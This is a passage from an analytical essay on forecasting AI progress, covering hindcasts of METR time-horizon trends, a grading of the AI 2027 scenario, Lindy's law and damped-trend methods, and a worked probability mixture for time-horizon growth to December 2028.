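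Developers may already have found the next law without outsiders recognising it, which is the main reason to estimate a higher chance than the last column gives. Learning during use is the most likely candidate, because companies could test it privately for months. Swarms could still qualify if the Microsoft and Berkeley result holds up more widely. A count of one or two is easier to defend than three. Since AI help raises the odds and harder problems lower them, a reasonable estimate is about a one in three chance that researchers find another law by late 2028, and about a one in five chance that it noticeably raises the capability of leading models by then.

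## Checking two-year extrapolations against what happened

Counting past discoveries gives one estimate of how likely a trend is to change. Forecasters can also take the trend line as it stood about two years ago, extend it to the present, and measure how far it is from what happened.

A fair check uses only what a forecaster could have known on the forecast date. The slope must also be estimated from data available then, because a growth rate estimated in 2026 and applied to GPT-4's time horizon would already reflect the outcome being forecast. The forecaster should also choose the starting model, the window and the scoring method before looking at the outcome.

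METR's series can't fully meet this standard because METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and measured the older models in retrospect. Nobody could have drawn the chart in 2023. Hindcasts can show whether the line would have held, but not whether anyone would have thought to extend it.

### From GPT-4 to February 2025

The first hindcast uses two models:

1. METR puts GPT-2 (February 2019) at about 2 seconds and GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes. That is 105-fold growth, or 6.7 doublings.
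2. The two releases were 1,489 days apart, so the doubling time is 222 days.
3. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 713 days after GPT-4, in February 2025. That leaves time for another 3.2 doublings, which gives a forecast of about 32 minutes.
4. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, with a 95% interval from 32 to 106. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9.

Most of that error comes from mixing two versions of the test suite. METR never retested GPT-2 on the newer suite, so its 2-second horizon comes from the older one. On the older suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 56 minutes. With these figures, the doubling time is 203 days and the forecast is 62 minutes, about 10% too high.

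A forecast from only two points, GPT-2 and GPT-4, is crude because it is sensitive to GPT-2's time horizon. With GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, a GPT-2 horizon of 0.5 seconds gives a forecast of 63 minutes for February 2025, while 3 seconds gives 27 minutes. METR argues that the choice between 0.5 and 3 seconds hardly matters for the long-run trend, because the slope would be similar.

Adding the two models in between, GPT-3 at 9 seconds and GPT-3.5 at 36 seconds, gives a doubling time of 218 days on the older suite. GPT-4 was above the fitted line, so the regression gives a lower forecast, 34 minutes, than starting from GPT-4's own value, as a random walk model would, which gives 52 minutes. The second forecast was much closer to the measured 56 minutes. The regression's 80% band, from about 6 minutes to 3 hours, contained the result but was too wide to be of much use for planning.

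### From GPT-4o to May 2026

The second hindcast starts in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. On METR's newer suite, GPT-4o has a time horizon of about 5 minutes, with an interval from 3 to 10. Two years later, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

| Slope used | Doubling time | Forecast for May 2026 | Forecast too low by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 222 days | 49 minutes | 20× |
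| GPT-2 to GPT-4o | 265 days | 34 minutes | 28× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 828 days | 9 minutes | 100× |

The forecast in the last row, which used the shortest window, was by far the worst. The horizon rose by less than half in the 14 months between the two OpenAI models in that row, so a forecaster who preferred recent data could reasonably have concluded that progress was stalling.

The choice of suite explains little of the error this time. Using GPT-4o's score on the older suite, which is as much as 9.2 minutes, raises the forecast to about 80 minutes, but that is still at least 12 times too low. METR's estimate also depends on the software that runs the tests. With different software, GPT-4o scored 6 minutes on the same older tasks.

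Noise in the latest measurements can't explain the gap either. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and he doubts that anyone can tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real. But even the bottom of that interval is about eight times the 36 minutes that the 222-day slope predicted for the model's release date.

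The most likely cause is the trend break. OpenAI released o1-preview four months after the forecast date, and the horizon then grew at least 192-fold in two years. That exceeds the 106-fold upper end of the rough 80% range calculated earlier from Farmer and Lafond's volatility rule, even though that range was based on a faster central trend than these hindcasts use.

Extrapolation missed by less in another series. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons from the WeirdML coding benchmark as 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 and 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. Extending that slope by 20 months gives 25 hours for February 2026, against a measured 38 hours (interval 22 to 62). This agrees with Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on WeirdML, but the forecast was partly lucky, because GPT-4's estimate has an interval of 4 to 51 minutes. Starting from 4 minutes would have given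 a forecast of roughly 500 hours, and starting from 51 minutes would have given roughly 7.

### METR's projection since March 2025

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, projected that AI systems would automate many month-long software tasks within five years if its results carried over to real work. The projection assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling about every seven months.

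So far, the extrapolated trend of seven-month doublings has been too slow. METR reports roughly sixfold growth in the first nine months, while the trend would have given 2.4-fold. Starting from 60 minutes in February 2025, the trend reaches about 3 hours a year later, when Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was about 12 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents measurements that METR published in November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The March 2025 line gives about 6 hours for September 2026, when Astra came out, and doesn't reach 40 hours, a working week, until spring 2028. If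 these figures hold up, the projection is more than a year and a half behind.

Even if the doubling time suddenly returned to seven months, the horizon would reach one month in late 2027, more than two years before the original deadline. The METR author who looked back on the paper in December 2025 thought it had done well on the long-run slope and the 2030 date, but that judgment is harder to defend now.

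According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR did warn in the paper that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points. Thomas Kwa, one of the authors, guessed in spring 2025 that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks that companies can use for RL, while ability on more realistic tasks would keep to the seven-month trend. His guess about well-defined tasks has been very accurate.

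The November results also give some support to the second half. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests show a lower level of ability but give little evidence of how fast it is rising.

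Internal data from OpenAI come closer to measuring the rate. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only slightly, from about 13 minutes to 16.

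In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on the horizon at 80% success. He calculates that forecasts converted from benchmark scores put it 33 times too high for OpenAI's work and 41 times too high for Google's, and that real progress is far slower than those forecasts imply. He is right that the forecasts are too high, and right about the pace of progress at high reliability. At 50% success, however, the horizon inside OpenAI seems to have grown faster than METR's original seven-month trend. Neither growth rate is precise, because both horizons come from extending a curve beyond two task lengths, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

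### What forecasters expected from benchmarks

Forecasters can use other knowledge besides the trend line that METR extended. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, two of them for language models. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from about 7% to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Their forecast was closer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. They predicted 57%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

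Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute erred in the same direction. The superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median date of 2035 for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The AI experts gave 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

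Later forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
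| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(Where o3 had already set a higher score during the survey, the table starts from that score.)

The median forecast was too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other five measures, though only trivially so on two of them. Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so a panel with more typical views would probably have been further off. On Cybench, Epoch AI found that many forecasters had called the test hard without extrapolating the trend in scores, or had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores.

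The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, with about half the error coming from the starting figure and half from the growth rate. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data for August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. A forecaster could easily choose a bad starting figure for METR's horizons too, by using a 12-hour estimate that later corrections would halve.

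Forecasting each input separately doesn't guarantee a better answer. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by projecting spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year and the real figure was 200%. After two years, that difference alone makes effective compute more than five times higher than forecast. She based the 30% figure mainly on image recognition, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains. She had named algorithmic progress as the input she was least sure of.

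### AI 2027

The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three years.

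The overall figure hides large differences between measures:

- **Software benchmark.** *AI 2027* had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue and valuation.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, four months after the scenario's leading company did.
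- **Time horizon.** METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had published, which contained an error.
- **Research speed-up.** Progress here was well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern compute, which they consider less central. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation looks about on track.

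The time-horizon grade may not last. The central trajectory predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours on METR's chart in early 2026. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach only about 23 hours by December. An accelerating curve can match the data for its first nine months and still be wrong by a factor of five a year later, so an early match is not a good test of its shape.

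The research speed-up may have moved the other way. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

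In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reads this as several months ahead of the scenario and adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, when AI was already helping a little, whereas *AI 2027* compares research with AI to research without it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result is a good reason to reconsider the scenario's worst grade, but not enough to reverse it.

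*AI 2027* describes in detail a path that its authors considered fast but plausible, rather than their median forecast. Progress at 65% of that pace is therefore weaker evidence against their judgment than the same error in a median forecast would be. Even so, their timelines became longer during 2025.

### Solar panels, birth rates and genomes

When official forecasters expect a trend to bend sooner than it does, as they did with solar power and birth rates, the error grows quickly. If solar installations grow by 30% a year, a forecast that holds them constant is 41% too low after two years.

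According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, birth rates may have flattened in South Korea but are still falling in Colombia and Chile. A forecast that a decline will eventually stop can be correct and still give the wrong figures for many years.

The cost of sequencing a human genome shows what happens when a trend breaks. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has published estimates going back to 2001, so we can repeat the two-year test at several dates. The figures below are rounded.

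| Forecast date | Years used for the slope | Forecast for two years later | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Since 2001 | $3 million | $70,000 |
| October 2009 | Since 2007 | $700 | $7,700 |
| October 2009 | Since 2001 | $12,000 | $7,700 |
| October 2011 | Since 2001 | $1,200 | $5,100 |

In early 2008, sequencing centres began switching to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and the cost fell about a hundredfold in two years. The forecast from 2007 was 43 times too high. A forecast made in late 2009 from only the new, steep slope would have been 11 times too low, while one based on the slope since 2001, which covered both methods, would have been off by a factor of only 1.5. Two years later the decline had nearly stopped, and the same long window gave a forecast four times too low.

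A forecaster looking at AI in late 2026 is in much the same position as a sequencing forecaster in October 2009, with about two years of unusually fast progress after a change of method. The genome case favours extrapolating from a long period that includes the fast years rather than from the fast years alone. But it is only one technology, and the easy savings in sequencing had run out by 2011 for reasons that may not apply to AI.

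### Memorable cases are not a sample

Alexander chose his cases, including the Wharton S-curve, because they were forecasts that levelled off too early. He could just as easily have listed trends that people extended too far, such as the move to supersonic airliners. Sequencing costs are famous because they fell so abruptly. None of these cases shows how often a two-year extrapolation fails.

Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament, the 2025 survey and METR's projection all mostly underestimated AI progress. Together they are weaker evidence that forecasters are too cautious than four independent results would be, because they cover overlapping years in one field and several of the errors have the same cause, the arrival of reasoning models. If progress slows in 2027, forecasters who have learned to correct upwards will all overestimate it.

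Complete records avoid some of this selection. The annual State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report grades its own predictions, though, and few of them probably extend a trend. The 48% hit rate also does not show whether the misses were too bold or too timid.

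The 6,391 hindcasts by Farmer and Lafond are still the better evidence for the typical size of an error, because they used every possible starting year for each technology instead of only the interesting ones. The AI cases are more useful for judging how large errors can get. One two-year straight-line forecast missed by at least a factor of 20 when a new method arrived four months after the forecast date, and an error band fitted to the earlier data would have given little warning.

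## Combining the uncertainties into one forecast

A single trend line can miss by a factor of 20 in two years, so it is safer to assign probabilities to several growth rates and combine them. Lindy's law, which uses only the trend's age, can provide a starting point for those probabilities.

### A default from the age of the trend

Suppose a trend will last T years in total, and a forecaster happens to look at it at a random moment in its life, when it is t years old. The share of its life that has already passed, t/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, or in other words if t/T is greater than t/(t + s). The probability of that is:

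P = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

This gives one half when s = t. With t = 7 and s = 2, it gives 22%, the figure *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports for AI.

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks this derivation is wrong. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that the random-moment argument works only when the forecaster doesn't know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the prediction depends entirely on which total durations seemed plausible beforehand. In 1999 Caves offered to bet J. Richard Gott, who had popularised the formula, $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. The formula gave each dog an even chance of doing so, but Gott declined, even at odds of 2:1 in his favour. None of the dogs lived that long. Caves accepts the formula only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale, such as the normal lifespan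 of a dog.

A second derivation doesn't need the random moment. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, assumes that a trend has a constant risk k of ending per year, but that nobody knows k, and that every value from zero to some high maximum K is equally plausible. A trend with risk k survives for t years with probability e^(−kt). Averaging over all the values of k gives:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt)

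The chance that a trend of age t survives another s years is S(t + s)/S(t), which is again t/(t + s). Here a trend's long life is evidence that its risk of ending was low all along, even though that risk has not fallen with age.

If the risk instead rises in proportion to the trend's age, the chance that a trend of age t survives another s years becomes (t/(t + s))², and a seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years. A rising risk is plausible for AI, because each further tenfold increase in compute is harder to pay for than the last.

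Ord reports that Gott tested his method on 44 Broadway plays, and that his 95% intervals contained the closing dates of all 42 that had finished. But for a trend that has lasted seven years, the 95% interval for how much longer it will last runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. That range is too wide to help much with forecasting a single trend, even if the method is well calibrated over many cases.

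### Choosing the start date

The age of the AI trend depends on which event marks its start, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists several candidates.

| Start of the trend | Approximate age in December 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Usual start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
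| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 2.25 years | 47% |

A two-year forecast depends on whether the time horizon's present growth rate will change, so it should count from September 2024, when the rate last changed. Counting from 2019 is right for judging whether the time horizon will stop growing exponentially, because it has kept growing that way since METR's earliest model.

However, if the apparent break in 2024 was partly luck, 47% is too high. Ord's method can account for both the seven-year length of the record and the one break in it. If breaks arrive at a constant but unknown rate, with every rate equally plausible in advance, the chance of no further break in two years is (7/9)², or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of a break. If every order of magnitude of the rate is equally plausible instead, the chance of a break falls back to 22%. Roughly 40% seems a fair default, with a range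 from 20% to 50%.

Lindy's law gives no information about the direction of the next break. If both directions were equally likely, the 47% would split into about 23% for a slowdown and 23% for a further acceleration. Improving on that even split requires considering what could cause a break in each direction.

### Who has to give a reason

People disagree about who should have to justify their forecast. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that anyone who claims AI will level off before some alarming point should either present a model of the causes, including data-centre growth and algorithmic progress, or explain why Lindy's law is the wrong default. The opposing view is that anyone who extends an exponential trend should explain where its inputs will come from, because the growth continues only if somebody keeps supplying them.

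Each side can present its own default as the cautious one. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, define a conservative forecast as one consistent with everything known about the present and the past. They recommend comparing any forecast with a no-change model, but note that a company that cuts the price of its baked beans by 20% should not forecast unchanged sales, because it knows how buyers respond to lower prices.

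For AI, "no change" could mean an unchanged level of capability or an unchanged growth rate. Forecasting an unchanged level while companies are building much larger data centres would repeat the mistake with the beans. Forecasting an unchanged growth rate may also be wrong, because part of the recent growth came from RL taking a larger share of training compute, and that share can't rise above 100%. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a golden rule?*, warn against applying conservatism automatically and say that no extrapolation method suits every problem.

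In a two-year forecast, the burden of proof should fall on anyone whose prediction depends on something new happening. Chips on order and data centres under construction are a reason to expect further growth, so a forecaster who predicts a complete halt has to name what would stop it. But growth should also slow because RL has limited room left to grow, and anyone who predicts doublings every three months has to name what will replace RL as a source of growth. A rate between the long-run and recent ones needs the least defence. Caves's objection supports the same conclusion, because AI has identifiable time scales, such as the years it takes to build a data centre, and these should count for more than the trend's age.

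### Shrinking the recent slope

A standard way to settle on a rate between the two is to shrink the recent slope towards the long-run one:

slope = w × recent slope + (1 − w) × long-run slope

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the error in the recent slope and τ is the typical difference between one period's true growth rate and the long-run rate. A noisy recent slope gets little weight unless growth rates often change by a lot.

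METR's doubling times correspond to 4.1 doublings a year since 2024 and 1.9 since 2019. Farmer and Lafond's volatility rule implies yearly shocks of about 1.4 doublings, and averaging over two years reduces the error in the slope to about 1 doubling a year. If τ is also 1 doubling a year, w is one half, and the shrunk slope is midway between the two rates, at 3.0 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 122 days.

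τ is the weak point, because one trend break is hardly enough to estimate it. Raising τ from 0.5 to 2 shortens the doubling time from 158 days to 100 and increases two-year growth from about 25-fold to about 160-fold.

Some forecasters also criticize shrinking. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend damping a short-term trend towards the long-term one when the two point in different directions. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, replies that he knows of no evidence for this rule. Every lasting change begins as a short-term departure, so a forecaster who always shrinks towards the old trend will miss the lasting changes. His example is a product whose sales stop growing, where shrinking towards the old growth rate makes the forecast too high. For AI in 2025, shrinking towards the old trend would have made the forecast too low.

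Gardner prefers a method that he helped to develop, the damped trend. Growth in each period is a fixed fraction φ of growth in the period before, so if b is the current growth per period, total growth over h periods is:

b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Forecasters estimate φ from the data. When Gardner and a colleague fitted the method to 3,003 series from a forecasting competition, the fit included some damping for 84% of them. The expected time before the trend changes is φ/(1 − φ) periods. If φ is 0.9 and each period is a quarter, that is nine quarters, which is also the age of the reasoning-model trend in December 2026.

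Applying the damped trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, with a starting doubling time of 89 days, gives 38-fold growth in two years if φ is 0.9 per quarter, 11-fold if it is 0.8, and 94-fold if it is 0.95. Without damping, growth is 295-fold. Gardner considers the damped trend the most accurate extrapolation method on average but accepts that its forecasts may be too low for strongly trending series. He also cites a review of 30 years of business forecasts, which found that most were too high and that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors. Recent AI forecasts have mostly been too low, so it is unclear how much of that experience applies to AI.

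### A mixture worked through

A forecaster who wants to take causes into account can divide the problem into three judgements. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

1. Present forms of scaling are enough to sustain roughly the recent growth for two years, with probability 0.5.
2. If they are not, researchers find another scaling law, with probability 0.45. Counting two discoveries in seven years gives 44%, and Lindy's law counted from September 2024 gives 47%. The agreement is weak support, because both use the arrival of reasoning models.
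3. If researchers find one, it matters in time, with probability 0.5.

Recent growth then continues with probability:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.61

The rate of "recent growth" is uncertain, so the 61% must be split between the full post-2024 rate and the shrunk one. The remaining 39% covers a return to the long-run rate and a near stall in which the horizon doubles only once.

| Doubling time | Weight | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years |
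|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20% | 8.2 | 295× |
| 122 days | 41% | 6.0 | 63× |
| 196 days | 29% | 3.7 | 13× |
| One doubling only | 10% | 1.0 | 2× |

The median is 63-fold, because the two slower outcomes have a combined probability of 39% and adding the 122-day outcome brings the total above 50%.

The weighted average of the doublings is 5.27, so the geometric mean of the growth factors is 2^5.27, or about 39. The arithmetic mean, which averages the growth factors themselves, is close to 90, and two thirds of it comes from the fastest outcome. It is the right figure for someone whose gains or losses rise in proportion to the horizon, but for most other purposes it gives that unlikely outcome too much influence.

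### Which judgement moves the answer

The next table changes one input at a time. The first three rows change a probability by 0.2 in each direction, and the last two move weight between neighbouring growth rates.

| Input | Values tried | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present forms are enough | 0.3 or 0.7 | 26× or 58× | 69× or 109× |
| Another law is found | 0.25 or 0.65 | 34× or 44× | 83× or 96× |
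| It matters in time | 0.3 or 0.7 | 35× or 44× | 83× or 95× |
| Weight on 89 days, taken from 122 days | 0% or 40% | 28× or 53× | 43× or 135× |
| Weight on one doubling, taken from 196 days | 30% or 0% | 27× or 47× | 87× or 90× |

Changing the probability that present forms of scaling are enough has the largest effect on the geometric mean, a factor of 2.2. When that probability is 0.3, the combined probability of the two slower outcomes passes 50%, and the median drops from 63-fold to 13-fold. The drop is so sudden because the mixture uses only four growth rates, which is a good reason not to quote the median of such a mixture alone.

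The chance of another scaling law has little effect on the forecast, because it matters only in the half of cases where present forms fall short, and then only half the time. The geometric mean falls only to 29-fold if researchers are certain to find no new law, and rises to 55-fold if they are certain to find one. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on RL's share of training compute and on what customers will pay for inference, rather than on predicting the next breakthrough.

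The mixture has no outcome in which growth keeps accelerating. Suppose 5% of the weight moves from the four growth rates, taken evenly, to the accelerating curve with 2,000-fold growth. The geometric mean rises only from 39-fold to 47-fold, but the arithmetic mean doubles to about 185-fold. Two people who agree on almost everything can therefore report very different averages.

The most influential input is a matter of judgement, so it helps to ask several people for it separately. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* cites seven studies in which combining experts' forecasts reduced error by an average of 12% relative to a typical expert's forecast. It recommends asking eight to twelve people whose biases are likely to differ, and advises against agreeing on the estimate in a meeting. Asking each person why their forecast might be wrong also helps a little. In one experiment, giving a single reason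 cut errors by 4%.

### Counting discoveries once

A long-run trend already includes the effect of discoveries made along the way. METR's 196-day doubling time is based on seven years in which RL and inference scaling arrived, and progress would probably have been slower without them. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds extra growth for a possible new scaling law is counting discoveries twice.

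On the 196-day trend, the horizon grows 13-fold in two years. If the forecaster adds a 22.5% chance (0.45 × 0.5) of a new law that takes effect with a year left and multiplies the final horizon by 3.3, the error raises the geometric mean to about 17-fold, although the evidence has not changed.

The opposite error is to extend one scaling law and leave out discoveries. The estimate of 11-fold growth from the room left to scale RL and inference does this, because it assumes that developers only do more of what they do now. This estimate should include the bonus, which raises it to about 14-fold.

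Astral Codex Ten argues that in the past, new methods let scaling continue once an older method had stopped converting extra compute into results efficiently. The post therefore expects that if language models stall, companies will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have, and progress will then resume at about the same rate from where it stopped. On this view, the trend line is the best forecast even for people who think today's models are a dead end.

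That may be right about the long run, but a short window can contain more discoveries than average. The trend since 2024 includes one major change of method in about two years, along with the cheap early expansion that followed it. Extending the 89-day slope assumes that something similar will happen in the next two years. The trend since 2019 spreads the same change over seven years, which is closer to the base rate.

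The mixture also has a mild form of the problem. Its 29% outcome is meant for the case where present forms fall short and no new law arrives in time, but it uses the 196-day trend, which past discoveries helped to produce. Replacing that outcome's 13-fold growth with the 11-fold estimate lowers the geometric mean only slightly, from 39-fold to 37-fold. Replacing it with the fourfold growth that follows if customers don't increase their spending per task lowers the mean to 27-fold.

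### Widening the range

Each of the four growth rates needs a spread rather than an exact value, to account for ordinary scatter and errors in the model. In the earlier example of twelve correlated models, the 80% band extended a factor of 3.5 in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 doublings. If we round that up to 1.5 and give each row of the mixture normally distributed errors with that standard deviation, the median is 42-fold and the 80% interval runs from about 3.5-fold to 370-fold. The geometric mean stays at 39-fold, but the arithmetic mean rises to about 150-fold.

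Some firm conclusions are possible even with a range this wide. The table shows the chance that the 50% time horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) or a working year (about 2,000 hours) by December 2028. The calculations start from either the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra or half of that, in case later corrections lower the figure as much as they lowered earlier ones.

| Horizon in December 2026 | Chance of a month by December 2028 | Chance of a year by December 2028 |
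|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 88% | 46% |
| 20 hours | 80% | 31% |

A month-long horizon is likely from either starting point. The chance of a year-long horizon depends heavily on the starting point, which nobody has measured precisely, so it would be wise to measure it better before refining the growth rates further. Both columns are for software tasks at 50% success, and the chances at 80% would be considerably lower.

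In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a different reason for wide distributions. Informed people who have seen the same evidence still disagree about when AI will transform the world, and a narrow forecast implies that most of them are wrong. He suggests that averaging the distributions of three experts with very different medians would be a reasonable way to make a forecast. The average is wider than a typical expert's distribution because it also includes the disagreement between the experts.

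He also warns against reporting one number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives 2028 as the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he sees only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Someone who hears only "2028" or "2030" will probably imagine a range of a year or two. "Somewhere between 3 and 400 times today's horizon, most likely a few dozen" summarizes the mixture more accurately than "39-fold".

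### What should change the weights by June 2027

The forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the weights after new measurements. To do this, the forecaster multiplies each growth rate's weight by the probability of the measurements under that rate, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

METR's usual error is a factor of two at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. The difference between two such measurements, taken six months apart, has a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 doublings. If the single doubling in the near stall is spread evenly over the two years, the weights change as follows.

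| Growth in six months | 89 days | 122 days | 196 days | One doubling | New geometric mean for two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 19% | 46% | 33% | 10× |
| 2× | 10% | 44% | 38% | 8% | 31× |
| 4× | 31% | 51% | 16% | 1% | 76× |

A doubling in six months changes the weights little, because all four growth rates are reasonably compatible with it. Six months without growth would change them much more, almost ruling out the 89-day rate and tripling the weight on a near stall. When the newest models have error bars wider than a factor of two, as they often do, the weights should move less than the table shows. As in fitting a trend, comparing the best models available on two fixed dates is safer than waiting for the next record.

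Evidence about causes should change the three judgements instead. These observations would matter most:

- A leading company discloses that RL already takes most of its training compute. This lowers the chance that present forms are enough, unless capability has kept rising quickly since RL reached that share.
- Customers begin to pay several times more per task for longer reasoning. This raises it.
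- Teams of agents beat a single agent at equal cost on many kinds of work, or a model keeps improving for months in one job without retraining. Either would raise the chance that the next law has already arrived.
- OpenAI's pause on its most capable models lasts for most of the six months, or other companies stop as well. This moves weight to the two slower outcomes, even if every scaling law still holds.

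A forecaster who writes down in advance how much a disclosure would change the forecast has less freedom to explain away unwelcome evidence. Suppose a disclosure is twice as likely if present forms are enough as if they are not. Seeing it would move the odds that they are enough from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.67 and the geometric mean from 39-fold to about 54-fold.

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers of this kind. They advise planners to revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also recommend tracking several indicators in real time, and looking for sudden changes as well as trends, because annual reviews would be too slow if major capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

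The indicators often share a source. If one new model sets a record on METR's tasks, raises Epoch AI's index and prompts its developer to announce faster research, those three reports are largely one observation. Applying Bayes' rule to each as if they were independent would shift the weights much too far.
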